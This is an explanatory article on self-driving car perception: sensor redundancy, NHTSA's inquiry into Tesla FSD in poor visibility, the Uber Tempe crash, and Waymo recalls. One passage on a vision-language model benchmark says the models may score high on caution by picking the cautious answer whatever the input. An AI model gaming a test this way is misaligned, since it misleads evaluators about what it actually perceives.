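A second kind of sensor makes the check much stronger. Suppose, with invented rates, that a camera detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead 99% of the time in clear air but only 10% of the time in dust. There is a vehicle at that distance half the time, and the car spends 1% of its time in dust. When the camera finds nothing, the probability of dust rises only from 1% to just under 2%, because the road may be empty. If radar detects a vehicle there and the camera still finds nothing, the probability rises to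 48%. A second such miss raises it to about 99%. This calculation treats the radar as always right. Real radars produce ghost echoes, so a car would need more than two such conflicts between the sensors.

A car with only cameras can compare their images, but sun or dust usually impairs all the cameras that face the same way.

### Can AI models tell when a sensor is impaired?

Some companies now use general AI models that interpret pictures and text to help with unusual scenes. Yan and colleagues tested whether such models recognise the limits of what the sensors have recorded. For scenes from the K-Radar recordings, each model received camera images and overhead views of the lidar and radar data, then answered multiple-choice questions. The models had to judge whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all, and which sensor gave the most reliable view of it. They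 also had to choose what a cautious car should do, identify the main risk, and decide whether a proposed path was safe.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the 14 existing models and for ObsDrive, which the researchers trained on questions of the same kind.

| Model | How well can this sensor observe the object? | Which sensor is most reliable? | Cautious action | Main risk | Is the path safe? |
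|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 43.6 | 19.4 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 54.5 | 27.7 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (Alibaba) | 34.2 | 44.1 | 99.8 | 60.1 | 79.2 |
| ObsDrive | 66.3 | 46.6 | 99.4 | 61.3 | 99.0 |

If every question in the first column offered all three levels, guessing would score about 33. The existing models were therefore weak at judging what a sensor could observe, although most chose the cautious action more than 90% of the time.

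A model could earn high scores for caution by choosing the cautious answer whatever the picture shows, and a car that behaved like this would also slow down on clear days. Yan and colleagues instead take the high scores as a sign that the models recognise uncertainty. One of their own experiments gives some support to the first explanation, because a smaller Qwen model scored between 93.6 and 94.7 on these questions whichever combination of sensor pictures it received.

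Other AI models drafted the questions and labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refined them. This may have helped Gemini's score, although human annotators checked the results. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, and later ones may do better.

### How fast is still safe?

When a car detects that its view is poor, it can compare the distance at which it can detect a hazard with the distance it needs to stop. If it detects hazards at distance d, reacts in time t and decelerates at rate a, its highest safe speed is √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With the earlier reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car that can detect a person 50 metres away can drive at up to 48 miles an hour.

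Slowing down is often the best response because the car keeps control and needs nobody's help. In the fog calculation earlier, a lidar could not detect a person in a dark coat beyond 24 metres when visibility was 100 metres, or beyond 17 metres when visibility was 50 metres. The highest safe speeds in those conditions are 32 and 26 miles an hour, and lower on a wet road. Slowing down works less well on a motorway, where other drivers may not slow down as much.

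### The US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When it cannot see well enough, its main fallback is the driver. On 17 October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how the system performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all with a version of FSD engaged. In one, the Tesla killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars.

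NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. It must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and estimates that the inquiry covers 3,203,754 cars. The agency also narrowed the alleged defect from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, in 2024, to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, in 2026.

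In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of that crash to NHTSA. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system, and in March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

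The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents. But a count of crashes without the miles driven in glare, fog and dust can't show whether FSD crashes more often in these conditions than human drivers do.

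### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the inquiry. The agency considers the document relevant to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. It requests the related emails, meeting notes and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to those changes.

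The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but the document could instead reject the claim in its title. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep marked parts of the company's initial response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. The request does not mention "Radar Saves Us".

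NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed and false warnings. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asks what studies supported the decision. It also asks which updates reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. For two detection programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requests the cut-off scores and the numbers of correct, missed and false detections.

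On the day of the letter, NHTSA also announced that it had closed its older inquiry into unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If Tesla cut false braking partly by making the software less sensitive, the same changes could have delayed real warnings. The figures NHTSA has requested could help show whether that happened.

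Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis.

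### How much warning does a driver need?

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 70 miles an hour towards a van stopped in its lane and hidden by dust. The car holds its speed until the driver brakes, then slows at 6 metres per second squared. The table shows the result for a driver who brakes a second and a half after the alert and for one who has been looking at a phone and takes three seconds.

| Time between alert and van | Driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | Driver reacts in 3 seconds |
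|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Hits at 70 mph | Hits at 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | Hits at 63 mph | Hits at 70 mph |
| 3 seconds | Hits at 46 mph | Hits at 70 mph |
| 4 seconds | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 55 mph |
| 5 seconds | Stops 28 m short | Hits at 34 mph |
| 6 seconds | Stops 59 m short | Stops 12 m short |

The quicker driver needs 4.1 seconds and the slower one 5.6. An alert that comes immediately before the crash helps neither of them.

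The time the system takes to notice the dust also matters. NHTSA asks Tesla for each interval separately, from when the dust comes into view to when the system recognises it, alerts the driver and switches itself off. If the dust begins 200 metres before the van, the car reaches the van in 6.4 seconds. A system that needs one second to recognise the dust and another to issue the alert leaves the driver 4.4 seconds. The quicker driver then stops with 9 metres to spare, and the slower one hits the van at about 48 miles an hour.

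An attentive driver may see the dust long before any alert. But NHTSA's letter says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard.

Some drivers may be asleep, and a yellow symbol without a chime is unlikely to wake them. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. Its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, had already emailed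 Tesla to object to a function that recommended FSD to drowsy drivers.

### When nobody is at the wheel

A driverless car has to stop safely by itself, and it needs working sensors to reach this minimal risk condition. To pull over, it has to find a clear place to stop and check that nobody is coming up beside it. If it loses all its sensors at 70 miles an hour and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 163 metres before stopping, which takes just over ten seconds, and it has only its last picture of the road to rely on. At 30 miles an hour, it travels about 30 metres before stopping.

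Diverse sensors can let a car keep driving instead of stopping in the road when one sensor is blocked. In a talk reported by Electrek, Waymo's Dolgov described a car that drove to its depot with a tree branch stuck on a sensor. He also said that a single leaf on a sensor can bring a robot to a complete halt.

The trip to the depot carried some extra risk because the car had less backup than usual. If its remaining sensors missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and it passed ten a mile, it would miss an average of 0.05 pedestrians on a five-mile trip to the depot and 1.5 over a 150-mile working day. Driving to the depot is much safer than staying in service, and it avoids leaving a stopped car in traffic.

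The branch was a fairly easy case because it affected one part of the car. Fog impairs all the cameras and lidars, and it may also cover the route to the depot.

### When stopping is dangerous

By the earlier calculation, a driver at 70 miles an hour needs nearly 130 metres to avoid a car that has stopped in the lane. If the car ahead is still moving at 26 miles an hour, the driver needs only about 62 metres, because they only have to slow to the same speed. With visibility of 100 metres, the driver can avoid the slow car but probably not the stopped one, unless its hazard lights are visible from farther away. A driverless car that can still perceive a short stretch of road should therefore usually drive slowly to an exit or the hard shoulder before it stops.

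Fog can also stop many cars at once. A fleet that shares one rule for when to stop could block several roads, much as halted Waymo cars blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Cleaning and weather limits

The car should first try to remove the cause. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out conditions that the car can overcome, such as ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights. Cleaning the lens also helps identify the cause. If a blurred picture sharpens after a wipe, the lens was dirty. If it stays blurred, the cause is probably fog or dust in the air, or a fault in the camera, and the car has to slow down or stop.

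A taxi company can avoid some of these decisions by keeping its cars off the road when the forecast is bad. This limit is part of the operational design domain. The company can use weather stations and reports from cars already out, so it does not depend on one impaired car to detect the fog. Local fog can still form during a trip, so each car also needs to detect when its own perception is degraded. The limit has to be something the car can measure, such as 100 metres of visibility, because "fog" can mean anything from a light haze to ten metres of visibility.

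The owner of a private Tesla, rather than a central operator, decides when to switch FSD on, partly based on what the company says about it. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. One is Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that described it as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency also asks Tesla to list the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

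## Why do cars with many sensors still misjudge road situations?

A car can detect a hazard accurately and still drive into it, because it also has to work out what the hazard means and how to respond. Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, and by the company's own figures have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Yet since 2025 some of them have driven into floodwater, past road-closure signs and past stopped school buses. Better sensing would not have helped in most of these cases.

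Four things can go wrong. In a sensing failure, the measurements contain too little information about the hazard for any software to find it. In a recognition failure, the measurements are good enough, but the software mislabels an object or fails to work out what it means, for example by detecting every cone in a row without recognising that the row closes the lane. In a priority failure, the software recognises the hazard but gives more weight to something else. In a rule failure, it recognises the hazard but follows an unsuitable instruction, such as slowing down when the car should stop.

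### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted the car with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software labelled the woman as the car approached at about 44 miles an hour.

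| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
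| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor faults. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, so radar and lidar gave the software more than three extra seconds. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, it needed about 43 metres to stop.

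The software wasted this time because it discarded the woman's previous positions, which helped it predict her path, whenever it changed her label. A tracker may need half a second to tell a walking person from a standing one, and here the label changed several times in little more than a second. Whenever a label lasted long enough, the software assumed that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

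The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the person at the wheel. If the car could no longer avoid a crash, the software would slow it only gradually. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the one-second wait and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at about 18 miles an hour, with roughly a fifth of the energy.

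The investigators said the probable cause was the employee's failure to monitor the road and the system. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. They also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor oversight of the people supervising its cars.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which used radar and a camera, might have saved the woman. Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a second, simpler braking system would probably have helped more than a twelfth camera. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's system operate during automated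 driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable.

### A pickup, a pole and some chains

A company that recalls vehicles in the United States sends the regulator, NHTSA, a form describing the defect and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix them with a software update, so a recall doesn't necessarily take them off the road.

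Waymo's first two recalls, in 2024, concerned objects that its software had detected but misjudged. In one, two cars hit the same pickup while another vehicle was towing it. The pickup pointed in a different direction from the tow vehicle, and the software mispredicted its movement. In the other, an empty car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 miles an hour. Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* reports that the software had given the pole a low damage score, which underestimated the harm of hitting it. The remedy included new software and a map update, according to the 2024 filing.

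The third recall, in May 2025, came closer to a sensing failure. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar objects between 2022 and 2024, none of which hurt anyone, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. A chain is hard for lidar to detect. The Boreas research car's lidar beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, or about 5 centimetres at 30 metres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. A lidar with finer spacing might have detected some of the chains earlier. But the regulator's staff found that several incidents involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would have avoided, so recognition was probably also a problem.

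### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, as reported in Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

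This was mainly a rule failure, because the software identified the danger but did too little about it. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and stopping for every puddle on a fast road would create another hazard. Depth is hard to judge because a camera or lidar mostly detects the water's surface. In principle, a car could calculate the depth from its map without a new sensor. Still water is level, so if the map shows the road dipping 60 centimetres below the water's edge, the water there is about 60 centimetres deep. The method would fail if the water was flowing fast or had washed the road away.

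On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. In the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, a spokesperson said the company had found "an area of improvement" and was working on further software safeguards. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

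### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road.

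The cars had recognised the bus and begun to yield to it, but their software prioritised not blocking it over the requirement to stay still. The aim of not blocking the bus was not new, but it caused trouble only after engineers changed the prediction software. Testing the new prediction software on its own might not have revealed the problem.

Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It also noted in its filing that the sensors that detect people were still fully working as the cars passed the buses. That reduces the risk to a child the sensors can see, but a child walking out from in front of a bus stays hidden until the last moment. Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 15 miles an hour still needs about 7 metres to stop.

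Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

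### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into scheduled construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure into lanes with active construction.

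In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes the failures to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo does not specify which cause applied to each of the seven Bay Area cars. Cones on a freeway stand many metres apart, so software that treats each one as a separate obstacle will find plenty of room between them. It has to recognise that the row closes the lane.

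Waymo passenger Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco that his car sped up as it went through a construction zone with police chasing it. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo's June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

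On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The police were running a traffic break, in which officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow everyone behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as rule-following.

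California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, including how its cars respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press. It continued freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel and said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

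On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. It had not finished a remedy for the recall involving closed lanes, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The incursions were rare, at about one closed-lane incursion for every 2 million miles on all roads. This assumes Waymo's cars drove at the mid-2026 rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, or roughly 22 million miles in the 40 days to 9 November. The rate per freeway mile was higher, because most of Waymo's service is on city streets.

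The events also came in clusters because the cars run similar software, so one confusing closure can mislead each car that reaches it. This is a common-cause failure across a fleet. Human drivers also copy one another's mistakes, but they do not all have the same weaknesses.

### An officer's hand signal

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. Reuters' shorter account, published in The Straits Times as *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also says the car followed the officer's directions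 before losing sight of the officer. Neither article mentions an injury. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

The car had understood the signal, so the failure was probably in the rule for what to do once the officer was out of view. No sensor on the roof can see through a passing lorry, although one on another car or at the roadside might have kept the officer in view. Remembering the instruction would be simpler. Trackers already estimate a hidden pedestrian's position for a few frames, and the software could similarly keep a "stop" instruction active until an officer waves the car on. But if the instruction never expired, the car would stay put after the officer had left, so designers have to decide how long an instruction lasts.

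### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion, and some stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

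Waits can become long when requests arrive only slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose ten staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 24 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue.

During a power cut, Waymo's cars recognised the dark traffic signals, but their rule for requesting help failed when thousands of signals went dark together. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. At least 63 needed manual retrieval, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation requests out of caution during its early service, when its fleet was smaller, and that it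 would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

### What failed in each case

The table sorts the cases by their most likely cause. Waymo's public descriptions are short, so some of the entries are judgements.

| Case | What failed | Would another sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Recognition, then the braking rule | No, radar and lidar detected the woman in time |
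| Towed pickup, 2024 recall | Recognition of how it would move | Unlikely |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Priority, because of the low damage score | Unlikely |
| Chains and gates, 2022–24 | Sensing, recognition or both | Possibly, such as a lidar with finer spacing |
| School buses, from 2025 | Priority at first, later causes under investigation | No |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Rule for requesting help | No |
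| Flooded road, April 2026 | Rule for acting | Perhaps, if it could measure depth |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Recognition of the closure | Unlikely |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Recognition, priority or both | Unlikely |
| Hand signal, May 2026 | Rule for acting when the officer was hidden | Only one with a different viewpoint |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Probably recognition or priority | Unlikely |
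| Traffic break, November 2026 | Probably recognition | No |

Only the chains and gates suggest that the car's own sensors provided too little data. A camera can already read a closure sign, and adding a lidar would not make the software give the sign more weight.

### What could help instead?

**Map updates** can give a car information about the road before it arrives. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a current list of roadworks could have kept the cars off those ramps. After the May incidents, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better. The car still has to recognise closures itself, because a map cannot show a traffic break that began a minute ago, and road crews sometimes close a different lane from the one they announced.

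**Remote staff** can interpret a scene that confuses the software, and Waymo's June remedy gave them more ways to help a car that has entered a freeway construction zone. But the car or a person must first detect that it needs help, and the cars that drove between the cones may not have detected a problem. Time is also short, because a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 290 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. Staff also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus drove on after a remote agent's mistaken confirmation, according to HeadTopics. During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

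Slower reasoning models could help with scenes that develop over several seconds, and Waymo's design already includes a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 58 metres while a model takes two seconds to respond. That delay is acceptable when the first closure sign stands several hundred metres before the cones, but too long when a child steps out between parked vans. Such models are also unreliable, and the leading ones that Yan and colleagues tested in bad weather often misjudged whether a path was safe. Waymo described its design in 2025, before the freeway incursions, so including a slower model is evidently not enough. Its filings do not show whether that model was running in the cars concerned, or whether its output reached the planner in time.

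Better scene understanding would not have prevented every failure, since the flooded car had already identified the danger. For failures like that one, engineers have to change the rule or the ranking and then retest the whole system, because the school-bus error appeared after a change to a different part of the software.

**Narrower service limits** work fastest because they don't require better software. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood and stopped freeway rides on the day of California's ban. But the company can set such limits only for hazards it can locate or forecast, and the limits also prevent a lot of safe driving. After the freeway suspension, Waymo still provided more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. School buses stop on those streets, so keeping the cars away from every bus would close much of the city to them on school mornings.

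## Are cameras alone enough for driverless cars?

Waymo's recalls mostly concern hazards that its cars detected and then misjudged. Extra sensors do little to prevent such failures, so a company could reasonably use only cameras, as Tesla does, and spend its money on software. Critics accept much of this reasoning but doubt that cameras alone can support driving with nobody at the wheel. According to Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026), neither camera-only cars nor those that combine several sensors reliably recognise exceptional situations.

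### The case for cameras

The main argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight, so cameras should give a computer enough information to drive. Engineers also design roads for human sight, with coloured traffic lights and written signs, so a self-driving car needs cameras but might manage without lidar.

There are also practical arguments for using only cameras. Cameras are cheap, and a company that puts the same ones in millions of cars can train its software on recordings from all of them. Musk also argues that lidar and radar confuse the software when they contradict the cameras, but this is mainly a problem when the software combines the sensor data badly.

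Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of this case. In the talk that Electrek reported, he called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a company that wants to roughly match human drivers or build a driver-assistance product.

### How Tesla came to rely on cameras

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. Tesla's cars then had cameras, a radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound pulses and mainly help with parking. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and it has never sold a car with lidar. Popa (2026) writes in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* that Musk called lidar a seductive "local maximum" in 2022, a design that works well but leads away from the best one.

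In 2021 Musk conceded privately that a high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written article and so a weak source, Tesla later developed such a radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but abandoned it because it made the combined signal worse.

In early 2026 Musk shared an image that he called a "photon count reconstruction" and said it showed that Tesla's cameras can see at night and in strong glare, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A camera normally converts its raw measurements into a picture for people to view. This reduces thousands of brightness levels to 256, so two dark greys that differ slightly in the raw data can come out identical. A neural network that takes the raw data as input still receives that difference.

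Using raw data cannot make up for light that never reached the camera. Suppose a grey kitten, 10 centimetres tall and 20 long, is sitting on grey tarmac 22 metres ahead, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 miles an hour. It covers about 85 pixels in the Boreas research car's camera. If its fur is 5% darker than the road, the random variation in the light collected from it has to be well below 5%, say 1%, for the difference to be clear. The camera must collect about 10,000 photons to achieve that, or 120 per pixel. With 10 per pixel, the variation is about 3.4%, and the kitten is hard to distinguish from noise in a single picture. Headlights, longer exposures and combining several pictures all help.

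Raw data also cannot recover a pedestrian from pixels that the sun has already filled, although a shorter exposure can keep them from filling.

### Tesla's night hours

In early October 2026, when Tesla extended its Austin taxi service by an hour, Musk wrote that the company was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". As Lambert pointed out, the service closed at midnight when it began, so its hours were still shorter than on the first day.

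| Date | Hours of Tesla's driverless taxi service |
|---|---|
| June 2025, Austin | 6 am to midnight |
| Early September 2026, six cities | 6 am to 10 pm |
| Early October 2026, Austin | Closing at 11 pm |
| Later in October 2026, Austin | Closing at midnight |
| From 12 November 2026, all its cities in Texas and Florida | 24 hours |

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in September that night service depended on the next technology planned for version 15 of the driving software, which he did not name, according to IT之家's *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (2026). The Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala reports that the 24-hour service followed a software upgrade. Tesla did not disclose how many cars would run at night or whether every night trip would be without staff on board, according to Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026).

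The change suggests that Tesla now considers the risk at night acceptable. Its cameras may have become better at detecting small animals, or it may have decided that the remaining risk was small enough. A published detection rate for animals in the dark would help show which.

The Boreas car's lidar would place about seven points on the kitten at 22 metres. That is very little evidence, but darkness wouldn't reduce it. Lidar doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid animals, though. DonanımHaber notes that a Waymo has run over a cat. A Tesla robotaxi hit a dog that ran into the street, but the dog survived, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

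### Are cameras as good as eyes?

Human drivers show that the light reaching the driver's seat carries enough information for a human brain to drive at a human level. They do not show that cameras record as much of that information as human eyes do, or that software uses it as well as a brain does.

A person with good eyesight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree wide where they are looking. The Boreas camera has about 25 pixels per degree, so its detail is less than half as fine, although cameras with more pixels or a narrower view can do better. A person can also lean forward to see past a van or lower the sun visor, while a car's cameras are fixed in place. Drivers don't rely on sight alone either, since they also hear sirens and feel rumble strips.

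Human driving depends on the brain at least as much as on the eyes. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, partly because of what they have learned about children when not driving. Software has to learn this from data, and adding lidar would not provide that knowledge.

But a driver looks in one direction at a time and may be tired, drunk or reading a message, while a set of cameras covers every direction all the time. A car could therefore see a little worse than an alert person and still crash less often than the average driver, so human-like sensing does not necessarily limit a car to human-like safety. The dispute is then about how many of the crashes that remain without inattention happen because the cameras recorded too little.

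### Learning from millions of cars

Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system in October 2026, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). If each subscriber drove 13,000 miles a year and used the system for half of them, the fleet would drive about 11 billion miles a year with it, over 50 times as many as Waymo's robotaxis drive. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would then occur about 113 times a year in Tesla's fleet and about twice in Waymo's.

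These miles are less useful for training than they appear. The cars have to recognise that something unusual has happened and send a recording, and a supervising driver often takes over before the software's mistake has any consequences. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit". It argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. That standard favours Waymo, which has the most driverless miles.

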